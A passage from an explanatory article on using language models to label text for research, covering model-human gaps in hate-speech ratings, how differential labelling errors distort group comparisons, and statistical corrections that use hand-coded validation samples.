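A question is difficult in this sense if only very hateful comments get a high rating on it, such as one about calls for genocide. Somewhat confusingly, a more "severe" rater is less likely to choose the more hateful answer for the same comment. If a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to choose either of two answers, a rater with a severity of −1 will choose the more hateful one 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 will choose it 27% of the time.

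Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how hateful each comment was from human ratings alone, then placed nine language models on the same scale, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All nine had a lower severity than the median person, meaning they rated comments as hateful more readily. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), meaning they flagged comments less readily.

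The models nevertheless ranked the comments much as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a separate scale from the nine models' ratings, its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. Many mismatches between a model and a person may therefore come from a different cut-off rather than a different reading of the comment. Because all nine models lean the same way, adding more of them to a panel would not balance out the difference.

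The lower cut-off is harder to correct for because it varied with the question and with the target of the comment. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity would predict, but they had a higher cut-off for dehumanization, violence and genocide, which they seem to have interpreted more literally than people did. All nine models had a lower cut-off for hatefulness in comments about Muslims, and generally a higher one for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the cut-off was higher in the more capable models and lower in the less capable ones. The shift was statistically significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group.

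The order of the questions also mattered. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, putting genocide first and sentiment last, most models became more severe, though the change was significant only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

The analysis also found a fault that could not be seen in the agreement scores. In the models' ratings, the five possible answers to the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide did not form a proper scale. Each step towards the most hateful answer should require a more hateful comment than the step before, but the steps were out of order. The models still had an alpha of 0.76 with one another on the question about violence.

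These results compare the models with human raters but don't show who is right. The human scale is a compromise between raters, and earlier work on the same collection found that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. A model that flags more comments than the median rater may be oversensitive, or it may be closer to the judgement of the people the comments attack.

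## How can mostly correct labels lead to false findings?

All nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol compared with human raters had a lower cut-off for calling a comment hateful when it was about Muslims. If a researcher used such labels to test whether Muslims attract more hateful comments than another group, the model's cut-off would partly determine the answer, even if most of the labels were right.

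A downstream analysis is any calculation that uses the labels as data, such as a share, a comparison between groups or a regression. For a yes/no label, the effect of errors depends on two rates. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the share of truly positive texts that the model labels "yes". Specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels "no". Together they determine how common the construct appears to be:

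apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

The first product is the positives that the model finds, and the second is its false alarms.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Suppose 30% of one party's speeches moralize and 20% of another's do. A model codes both parties' speeches with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The first party's apparent share is 27.5% (24% found plus 3.5% false alarms), and the second's is 20% (16% plus 4%). The second figure is exactly right, but only because the misses and the false alarms happen to cancel out. The parties now seem to differ by 7.5 points instead of 10. When both groups have the same error rates,

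apparent difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

so here the model's labels preserve three quarters of the difference.

If the model's error rates are the same for both groups, its errors can't create a difference when the true shares are equal, and they can't reverse a real difference unless the model does worse than guessing. But they make real differences easier to miss. With 290 speeches per party, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference would be about 80% with perfect labels and about 57% with the model's labels. Using about 500 speeches per party would raise the second figure to 80%.

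### Unequal error rates can invent one

Suppose 20% of the texts in each of two groups are positive. The model's sensitivity is 0.80 in both groups, but its specificity is 0.95 in group A and 0.90 in group B, perhaps because group B uses more heated language.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly positive | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positives the model finds | 800 | 800 |
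| False alarms | 200 | 400 |
| Labelled "yes" | 1,000 (20%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| Correct labels | 92% | 88% |

The model labels about 90% of all texts correctly, but its labels show a 4-point difference that doesn't exist, with a p-value of about one in a million. This is differential error, meaning that the error rate depends on another variable in the analysis. Differential error can also reverse a real difference. If the true share of positive texts in group A were 22%, the labels would show 21.5% for A and 24% for B, so A would appear to have a smaller share than B even though its true share is larger.

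More text makes this problem worse. With 500 texts per group, the same 4-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.13, and a careful researcher would draw no conclusion from it. But a model can label 10,000 texts as easily as 1,000, and in larger samples small biases look like firm findings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for regressions between small, roughly random errors, which mainly shrink coefficients, and large systematic errors, which make estimates inconsistent. Inconsistent estimates don't approach the truth however much data the researcher adds.

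A less accurate coder can therefore distort a finding less than a more accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 health records in which a new drug raised the risk of an adverse event, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. A coder who was right 85% of the time and made errors at random produced an estimate of 0.62, which was closer to the truth than the estimates from two more accurate coders. One of those was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of the events among patients on the drug and only 1% among the others, which produced an estimate of 0.37. The other was right 93.8% of the time but missed 3% of the events among patients on the drug and 30% among the others, which produced an estimate of 1.43.

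Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, and a gap between 1% and 25% is extreme. Whether real models make errors of this kind has to be tested.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

Mostly correct labels led to false findings in a study of interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. For *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had 2,407 open-ended interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them, answer by answer. The study used 19 of their codes, such as religious aspirations, low educational ambition and reliance on God. Three 2023 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then coded the same answers. Each prompt contained detailed instructions and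 four worked examples with reasoning.

GPT-3.5 was the best of the three, with 90.9% of its labels correct, but its average F1 was only 0.41 because most of the codes are rare. All three models applied most codes too often, and overused some much more than others. The sociologists had found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while GPT-3.5 found them about three times as often. A researcher relying on GPT-3.5's labels would have misunderstood what these parents want for their children, even without comparing any groups.

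Ashwin and colleagues tested for differential error by regressing each model's errors on the characteristics of the people interviewed, including refugee status, sex, age, education, income and experience of trauma. If the errors were unrelated to these characteristics, about one of the 19 codes would show a significant relationship by chance. Ten codes showed one for GPT-3.5, and eight did for each Llama model.

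GPT-3.5's labeling errors changed the findings about low educational ambition. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed it significantly more often than hosts, and the child's sex made no clear difference. According to GPT-3.5's labels, hosts expressed it more often, but not significantly so, and parents of sons were significantly more likely to express it than parents of daughters.

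The models may have relied on surface cues that are more common in some people's answers. They probably weren't responding to refugee status itself, because they labelled single exchanges between interviewer and parent. Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contain little about these communities. Translation may also have contributed, because the models were given machine translations into English, and answers in Rohingya had first been translated into Bengali.

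For comparison, the researchers trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels, using a method they had helped to develop. The classifiers' errors correlated with the interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. This shows that nothing in the interviews made such errors inevitable. Pita also takes it as proof that the difficulty of the task wasn't to blame, but the classifiers had learned from hundreds of examples how this team coded, while the language models had seen four per code.

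These models are now very old. The journal version that Ashwin and colleagues published in 2025 adds Llama 3 and comes to the same conclusion, but Llama 3 is old too.

### How often conclusions change

One set of interviews can't show how common the problem is. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on coding text with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but only four mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions. They then collected 37 coding tasks from 21 data sets, including party manifestos, survey answers and the tweets about content moderation that Gilardi and colleagues had used. They ran each task with five to seven prompts on 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, all released in 2024 or 2025.

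The labels fed into tests of 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts, for example by asking whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, or whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to treat content moderation as a problem. Baumann and colleagues ran one regression with the human labels and another with each configuration's labels, and distinguished four ways in which the model's result could be wrong:

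- A Type I error is a false positive: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't.
- A Type II error is a missed effect: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
- A Type S error is an error of sign: both differences are significant, but they point in opposite directions.
- A Type M error is an error of magnitude: both differences are significant and point the same way, but their sizes differ.

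The overall risk combines the rates of the first three:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2.

The Type I rate covers only hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference, and the other two rates cover only hypotheses for which the labels do show one. Dividing by two gives these two sets of hypotheses equal weight, so the risk is the share of wrong conclusions a researcher could expect if half of the differences tested were real.

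| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positive | Missed effect | Wrong sign | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

Even the strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. The smallest did so about half the time, hardly better than random labels. With all the models, missed effects were more common than false ones, as expected if ordinary errors were shrinking the differences.

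The false positives are harder to explain this way. Random labels produced false positives in only 8% of cases, because errors unrelated to the groups rarely create a difference between them. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate but produced false positives in 26% of cases, which suggests that the model's errors often differed between the groups being compared.

The design may have encouraged such errors. Slightly more than half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a keyword, such as "Trump" or "economy", with texts that didn't. A word in the text can influence a model directly, whereas the author's age or sex can influence it only through how the author writes. The rate of false positives could therefore be lower in studies that compare authors, although the Bangladeshi interviews show that it isn't always low.

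When the model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was usually inaccurate. For GPT-4o, these estimates differed from those based on human labels by 41% on average, and only 2.7% of them were within 10%. This matters more to researchers who want to know how large a difference is than to those who only want to know whether it exists.

The risk also varied greatly between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology, factual accuracy and framing. Accurate labels generally reduced the risk, but not reliably. On one two-category task with 489 essays, some configurations had a weighted F1 (an average over the categories that gives larger ones more weight) of 0.93, yet half of their conclusions were wrong. On a task about whether tweets were relevant to a topic, configurations with an F1 of 0.96 still had a risk of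 16%.

Larger models had a lower risk, but the gains diminished with size. For Llama, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk by almost 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by another 5. Baumann and colleagues infer that scale alone may not solve the problem, which is a reasonable reading of models from 2024 and 2025. But they also found that models with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had a lower risk, and the leading models have improved greatly since then.

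### Accidental errors and deliberate choices

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher configures a model. The name alludes to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. Configuring a model changes the data itself, so a researcher can exploit choices both in producing the data and in analyzing it.

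The 31% is the chance of a wrong conclusion when an honest researcher picks one reasonable configuration without looking at the result. A dishonest researcher can try many configurations and report only the one that gives the desired answer. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration in the study produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one configuration hid it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. A reader who sees only the reported configuration could not tell that it had been chosen for its result.

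A dishonest researcher who used only the seven best models could still find a false positive for about 70% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Seven models with at least five prompts each make 35 or more configurations. If each had an independent 26% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive for almost every such hypothesis. The actual figure is lower because configurations tend to go wrong on the same hypotheses.

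Many cases probably fall between accident and fraud. A researcher who gets a puzzling result may decide the prompt was unclear and rewrite it, but is unlikely to rewrite a prompt that confirmed their theory. Even if each change is sensible, the final result will lean towards what the researcher expected.

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to look for what predicts the risk of a wrong conclusion. Whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10% and the F1 score for 8%. Prompts seemed to matter surprisingly little, given that rewording one can change a conclusion. Whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was together accounted for about 0.1%.

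The choice of prompt could still lead to wrong conclusions. The whole regression explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, and the 0.1% is a share of that 15%. The regression also included the F1 score, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, the improvement counted towards F1. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide part of the prompt's effect.

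More importantly, the regression measured only whether one type of prompt was worse on average. Suppose two prompts each lead to wrong conclusions on 30 of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap. Their average risk is identical, so the type of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. Yet for 60 of the 100 hypotheses, the choice of prompt determines whether the conclusion is right. Following general advice on writing prompts therefore doesn't remove the risk, and a researcher can easily exploit it by trying several prompts and reporting the one that gives the result they want.

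### Is the human result the right one?

In these figures, "wrong" means different from the result with human labels, which is also uncertain. Suppose human coders find moral rhetoric in 200 of 1,000 texts from one group and in 235 of 1,000 from another. The p-value is about 0.058, so the difference isn't significant. If a model gives the same labels except for two more "yes" labels in the second group, the p-value falls to about 0.045. Baumann and colleagues would count this as a false positive, although the estimated difference rises only from 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points. A second team of careful human coders could easily disagree with the first about two texts in 2,000.

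This objection is strong near the significance threshold. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate was close to 70%. Baumann and colleagues concede that the human-label result is itself an estimate, and that when one result is significant and another isn't, the difference between them may not be significant. They defend the measure by noting that social scientists commonly report their results in terms of significance, but this means the 31% partly reflects a bad habit of researchers rather than bad labels.

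The objection explains only some of the errors. Both regressions used the same texts, so sampling luck affected them equally and only the labels differed. Error rates also stayed high when the p-values were far from 0.05. And some significant differences became significant in the opposite direction, which a couple of disputed texts can't cause. This happened for 4% of the real differences with the best models and 16% with the worst.

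Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the coders disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error, so we can't tell from their study how often a second human team would have reached a different conclusion. Removing those texts makes the reference labels more dependable, but real studies have to include ambiguous texts like these.

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) come closer to the right comparison. They had both research assistants and language models recode conversations between participants in experiments from three published articles. The models differed from the assistants no more than the assistants differed from the original coders. The models' labels also largely reproduced the articles' qualitative conclusions, though in some cases they agreed poorly with the assistants' labels or failed to reproduce a statistical result. Three articles are too few to estimate a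 general rate, but they suggest that some of the changes blamed on models would also occur with a new team of human coders.

### The same texts with a different model

Researchers can also avoid relying on an uncertain human standard by comparing models with one another. If two models that look equally good lead to different conclusions from the same texts, at least one conclusion must be wrong, whatever human coders would have said.

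Models with similar scores often make different mistakes. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Even models that got more than 60% right disagreed with one another on 16 to 38% of the questions.

Yang and Wang then took the essays from an earlier trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 American schoolchildren, had eight models score them in place of the trained human raters, and reran the original analysis. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme improved the children's writing, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B, all below the 0.44 found with human scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (gpt-oss-120B, at 0.73) gave a fairly small effect, while Gemma came closest to the human estimate with a correlation of only 0.65.

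In a second reanalysis, the choice of model changed the direction of the finding. The original study found that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news and blames bad news on outside forces. Some models reproduced this result, but with others, officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu did this on a much larger scale in 2025, relabelling the data of 14 political science studies with 15 models. Yang (2025) reports that the new estimates varied widely and often altered the original conclusions. According to the online notes *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, 37% of conclusions changed. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, defines a change as a different sign or a different result on statistical significance. The standard deviation of the estimates was 1.9 times their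 mean. In some cases, the result went from strongly negative to strongly positive with the same prompt and data.

The 37% is close to Baumann and colleagues' figures and has a similar weakness. Some of the original labels came from classifiers rather than people, so a changed conclusion isn't always a mistake by the language model. But Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. With agreement that low, the models were often measuring noticeably different things, so it isn't surprising that some conclusions changed. Agreement was higher where the text stated the evidence explicitly, and the models agreed more with the original labels on tasks where they also agreed more with one another.

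Nobody seems to have repeated the 37-task study with the leading models of late 2026, so what the 31% would be today is unknown. Newer, smaller studies suggest that the problem now depends heavily on what is being measured. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models from different providers to measure several properties of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The regressions led to consistent conclusions across providers for sentiment and uncertainty, but for climate risk and for how clear and specific the managers were, the coefficients differed in size, sign and significance.

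*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also finds that the effect of switching models is hard to predict. In one of its data sets, 48% of the labels were wrong, the errors were concentrated on the party variable, and the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign. In another, on political incumbents, switching models hardly changed the estimate because the models made similar errors. Decoders, the models that generate text, overestimated the effect, so a researcher who compared only decoders would have seen a stable estimate and might not have realized it was wrong.

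## Can a small hand-coded sample correct for the model's errors?

Comparing several models can reveal that a result is unstable, but it can't show how far each model's codes are from those that careful human coders would have given. To measure that, researchers need a validation sample, a random selection of the texts that people also code by hand. Studies often use this sample only to report an accuracy or F1 score. Methods published since 2023 use the same hand-coded texts to correct the study's estimates.

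### Subtracting the estimated error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's labels for the whole collection. They then use the hand-coded sample to estimate how wrong the resulting figure is, and subtract that error. For the share of texts that are positive,

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample).

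Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that, for an average, this correction is the "difference estimator" long used in survey statistics. They extended it to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning system.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts for moral rhetoric and marks 24.0% of them. People code a random 500 of these texts, with the following results:

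| 500 hand-coded texts | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 86 | 36 | 122 (24.4%) |
| Model: no | 14 | 364 | 378 |
| Total | 100 (20.0%) | 400 | 500 |

In the sample, the model's share is 4.4 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 24.0 − 4.4 = 19.6%.

The uncertainty has two sources, since both the sample and the collection are finite:

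standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / hand-coded texts + variance of the model's labels / all texts).

Each label is scored 1 if it is a false positive (7.2% of the sample), −1 if it is a miss (2.8%) and 0 if it is correct. These scores have a variance of about 0.098, and the model's labels have a variance of about 0.182, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Labels used | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
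|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 24.0% | 0.4 points | 23.2 to 24.8% |
| 500 hand-coded texts only | 20.0% | 1.8 points | 16.5 to 23.5% |
| Both, with the correction | 19.6% | 1.5 points | 16.7 to 22.5% |

The model's labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it excludes both of the other estimates. Without the model, the researcher would have to hand-code about 750 texts to reach a standard error of 1.5 points. Adding the model's 10,000 labels therefore improves precision about as much as hand-coding roughly 250 more texts. The gain is modest, but the labels cost very little.

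### A corrected label for every text

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method for social scientists, called design-based supervised learning. It gives each text a corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being hand-coded.

For texts that nobody hand-coded, the second part is zero and the model's label doesn't change. In the example, each text had a 5% chance of being hand-coded, so each error found in the sample stands for 20 in the collection. A false positive gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05 = −19, and a miss gets 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05 = 20. The 10,000 corrected labels add up to 2,400 − 36 × 20 + 14 × 20 = 1,960, which is again 19.6%.

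A corrected label of −19 is meaningless as a description of one text, but the corrected label is right on average. If the model wrongly labels a text "yes", the corrected label will be 1 in the 95% of possible samples that leave the text out and −19 in the 5% that include it. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the human label. The errors cancel in this way however bad the model is, so the method needs no assumption about how the model makes its errors, but it does require that 5% be the true chance of selection.

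To run a regression, the researcher uses the corrected labels as the outcome in place of the human labels. Egami and colleagues also replace the model's label in the formula with a better prediction of the human label, made by a small classifier that uses the model's label and other information about the text. They divide the texts into five groups and train the classifier for each group only on hand-coded texts from the other four, so that no text's own human label affects its prediction.

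They tested the method on 18 data sets with models that are now old. One test used 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained coders had sorted by topic, to estimate how a bill's topic related to its sponsor's party, ideology and chamber. With GPT-3's labels, the typical error of the corrected estimates was 14% smaller than that of estimates from the hand-coded sample alone. Giving GPT-3 five worked examples raised the improvement to 31%.

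In the other 17 data sets, the goal was to estimate how common each category was. For misinformation, the open model Flan-UL2 was right 78% of the time, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and nominal 95% confidence intervals based on those labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction with 100 hand-coded texts, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using human labels alone, a reduction that would otherwise take about 35 more hand-coded texts. The correction also worked for toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, but the model's labels added almost nothing to the human ones. They reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.9 points, about as much as four more hand-coded texts would.

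### Comparing groups

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out the same approach for economists. They ask researchers to define the label they would assign if they had time to read every text carefully. A model's labels are safe to use uncorrected in every possible analysis only if they match the researchers' labels on every text, since even a few errors may be differential, meaning that they depend on other variables in the analysis.

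To apply their correction when the label is the outcome of a regression, the researcher first regresses the model's labels on the explanatory variables. The researcher then regresses the model's errors (its label minus the human label) on the same variables in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first.

This correction removes the false 4-point difference between the two groups in the previous section's example. If people code 250 of the 5,000 texts in each group, they will find that, on average, the model overstates group B's share by 4 points and gets group A's right. Subtracting these average errors leaves no difference between the groups.

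But the corrected difference is much less certain. Its standard error is about 2.9 points, compared with 0.8 for the uncorrected labels and 3.6 for the 500 hand-coded texts alone. A real difference of 4 points would be statistically significant only a little more than a quarter of the time.

Ludwig and colleagues also tested the correction on congressional bills, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano with various prompts. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. Most uncorrected regressions were substantially biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased for every model, prompt and topic, and their 95% intervals contained the right value about 95% of the time. They were also more precise on average than regressions on the 250 human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 hand-coded bills.

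Ludwig and colleagues argue that the correction also limits what a researcher can gain by trying many prompts, because whichever prompt is used, the corrected figure estimates the result that human labels would give. These estimates will still differ by chance, so a dishonest researcher could choose the most convenient one, but the range of available answers is much smaller.

### When the model's labels add little

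If a correction gives the model's labels full weight, the resulting estimate can be less precise than one from the hand-coded texts alone. Suppose 5% of texts are positive, and a model finds 80% of them and correctly rejects 95% of the others. The model labels about 94% of texts correctly, but its errors vary more from text to text than the human labels do (a variance of 0.056 against 0.048), so the corrected estimate has a larger standard error.

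*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adding a weight w:

corrected share = people's share in the sample + w × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample).

A weight of 0 leaves the model out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The method estimates the best weight from the data, and *PPI++* reports that the result is "essentially never worse" than using a weight of 0 or 1.

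In the example with 10,000 texts, people agreed with 70% of the model's "yes" labels and said "yes" to 4% of the texts it labeled "no". A "yes" from the model raises the chance of a human "yes" by about 67 points instead of 100, so the model's labels should get about two thirds of full weight. The exact best weight is slightly lower, 0.64, because the collection is finite. With this weight, the estimate is 19.7% and the standard error falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points. The model's labels now improve precision as much as about 480 more hand-coded texts would, instead of 250.

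*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of hand-coded texts needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the example, R² is about 0.51, so the model can replace at most about half of the hand-coding. When there are plenty of texts, this limit applies to any unbiased method that estimates a share from a random hand-coded sample and the model's yes/no labels alone.

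For yes/no labels, Chen and colleagues calculate R² from the model's sensitivity and specificity and the true share. Their formulas reduce to

R² = true share × (1 − true share) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (apparent share × (1 − apparent share)).

The next table applies this to a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

| True share of positive texts | R² | Hand-coded texts needed to match 1,000 without the model |
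|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 425 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 440 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 665 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 820 |

The model recognizes positive and negative texts equally well in every row, but it saves much less work when the construct is rare, because most of its "yes" labels are then wrong. A researcher studying a construct as rare as purity in the Reddit comments (2%) would still have to hand-code about four fifths as many texts as without the model. In comparisons between groups, the saving depends on R² within each group, so a model that works well for only one group helps mainly with that group's estimate.

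Researchers can get more information from the same model by recording the probability it assigns to each possible label. Most studies record only the most likely label, so a "yes" at 51% counts the same as a "yes" at 99%. *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that whether researchers keep the probabilities can materially affect the precision of regressions corrected with human labels.

### Choosing which texts to hand-code

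A random sample of 500 texts includes many easy ones, and checking the model's labels on those reveals few errors. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use a method called confidence-driven inference, which directs the coders' effort towards texts that the model is likely to get wrong.

The model labels every text and gives the probability that each label is right. As human labels come in, a small program estimates how often the model errs at each level of confidence. The chance of hand-coding a text is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For a yes/no label, the expected squared error is the expected error rate. If the model errs on 4% of the texts it is sure about and 36% of those it is unsure about, an unsure text is three times as likely to be selected, because the square roots are 0.2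 and 0.6. Dividing each correction by the text's chance of selection keeps the uneven sampling from biasing the result, and a weight like the one in *PPI++* limits the influence of poor model labels.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this kind of correction with GPT-4o on three collections of 2,000 to 5,480 texts, hand-coding about 500 from each. They measured the gain in effective sample size. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels, combined with the model's labels, gave an estimate as precise as 650 human labels alone would give. Their confidence intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

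| Quantity estimated | Gain from confidence-driven inference | Gain from random sampling with full weight | Model's labels only: intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
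| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

With human labels included, both methods produced intervals that contained the true value about 90% of the time or more. The model's labels alone did worst on the global warming collection, where they gave an association in the wrong direction, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on that collection than on any other (kappa of 0.57).

Choosing the texts well explains only part of the advantage in the table. The random-sampling version also gave the model's labels full weight, which is probably why it did worse than human labels alone on politeness. A fairer comparison would have used the best weight in both versions.

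Confidence-driven inference also needs the model's stated confidence to be informative. If it isn't, Gligorić and colleagues warn, the estimate can be less accurate than one from a random sample, or even from human labels alone. Confident mistakes are a particular problem because a mislabeled text that had only a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors if it is selected, and one such text can noticeably shift the result.

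Researchers who measure several constructs also have to divide the coders' time among them. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) cites work by Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) on how to allocate human labels across several estimates.

### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested how well such methods prevent false conclusions in their 37 coding tasks. They combined three ways of selecting texts for hand-coding (at random, by lowest confidence, or by predicted error) with three ways of using the human labels. A researcher could analyse the human labels alone, replace the model's labels with them only on the hand-coded texts, or use them to correct for the model's errors. For the last two uses, they also tried three ways of choosing the model, which made 21 remedies in all.

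The false positive rate was about 10% with 100 randomly chosen human labels and no model, but 30 to 38% with the model's labels alone or an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably.

However, the corrections missed many more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than the uncorrected mixture's. This gap overstates the corrections' weakness, because the uncorrected mixture finds more differences partly by treating thousands of doubtful labels as certain, which also causes its many false positives. Baumann and colleagues also counted a difference as real if it was significant with human labels for the whole data set, and a sample of 100 hand-coded texts can't be expected to detect all of those differences.

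With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the model's labels, including the corrections. Using only the human labels also missed the fewest real differences at every rate of false positives. Model labels reduced the risk only when there were very few human labels.

This may not contradict the finding that a well-chosen weight never makes an estimate worse, because that finding mainly concerns large samples. A method that has to estimate weights or train a classifier on 100 texts adds noise of its own. Baumann and colleagues' data sets were also small, with at most about 10,000 texts per task, and in some tasks 1,000 hand-coded texts made up more than half of the data. If people code 1,000 of 1,600 texts, the model can contribute only the other 600. With an R² of 0.5, Chen and colleagues' formula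 then gives a variance reduction of about 19%, compared with almost 50% for a collection of a million texts.

Anyone with a few thousand texts may therefore do best to have people code as many as possible and not use the model. The result is weaker evidence about very large collections, or about models more accurate than GPT-4o, the best in the study. Choosing the model that did best on the hand-coded texts lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

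### What the corrections assume

Every text must have a known, nonzero chance of being hand-coded. Researchers often break this rule by checking only the texts the model marked as positive. In the example with 10,000 texts, they would find that about 30% of the "yes" labels were wrong and lower the estimated share from 24.0% to 16.9%. They would never find the misses, which make up nearly 3% of the collection. Coding only the texts with the lowest confidence scores causes a similar problem, because it leaves out the errors with high scores. Researchers can give some texts a much higher chance of being coded than others if the calculation accounts for the difference.

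The hand-coded texts must also come from the collection under study. A researcher who corrects labels for this year's posts with a sample from five years ago has to assume that the model makes the same errors on both. Gligorić and colleagues note that the relation between wording and perceived politeness may change over time, which could make the correction misleading. Egami and colleagues designed their method for collections that are complete before the hand-coding starts.

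For the method to be valid, the model's labels must also not depend on the hand-coded texts used for the correction (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). If a researcher rewrites a prompt until the model matches the human coders on 490 of the 500 texts, the errors on those 500 will understate the errors on the rest. The correction will be too small and the confidence interval too narrow.

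The simplest solution is to develop the prompt on one set of hand-coded texts and estimate the errors on another, but this leaves fewer human labels for estimating the errors. Researchers who train their own classifier can instead use the method Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. The researchers train the classifier several times, each time leaving out a different part of the hand-coded texts, and estimate the errors on the part left out. This uses every human label for both training and estimating errors. Zrnic and Candès found that it consistently gave more precise results than setting some of the labels aside for training.

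### When the human labels are wrong

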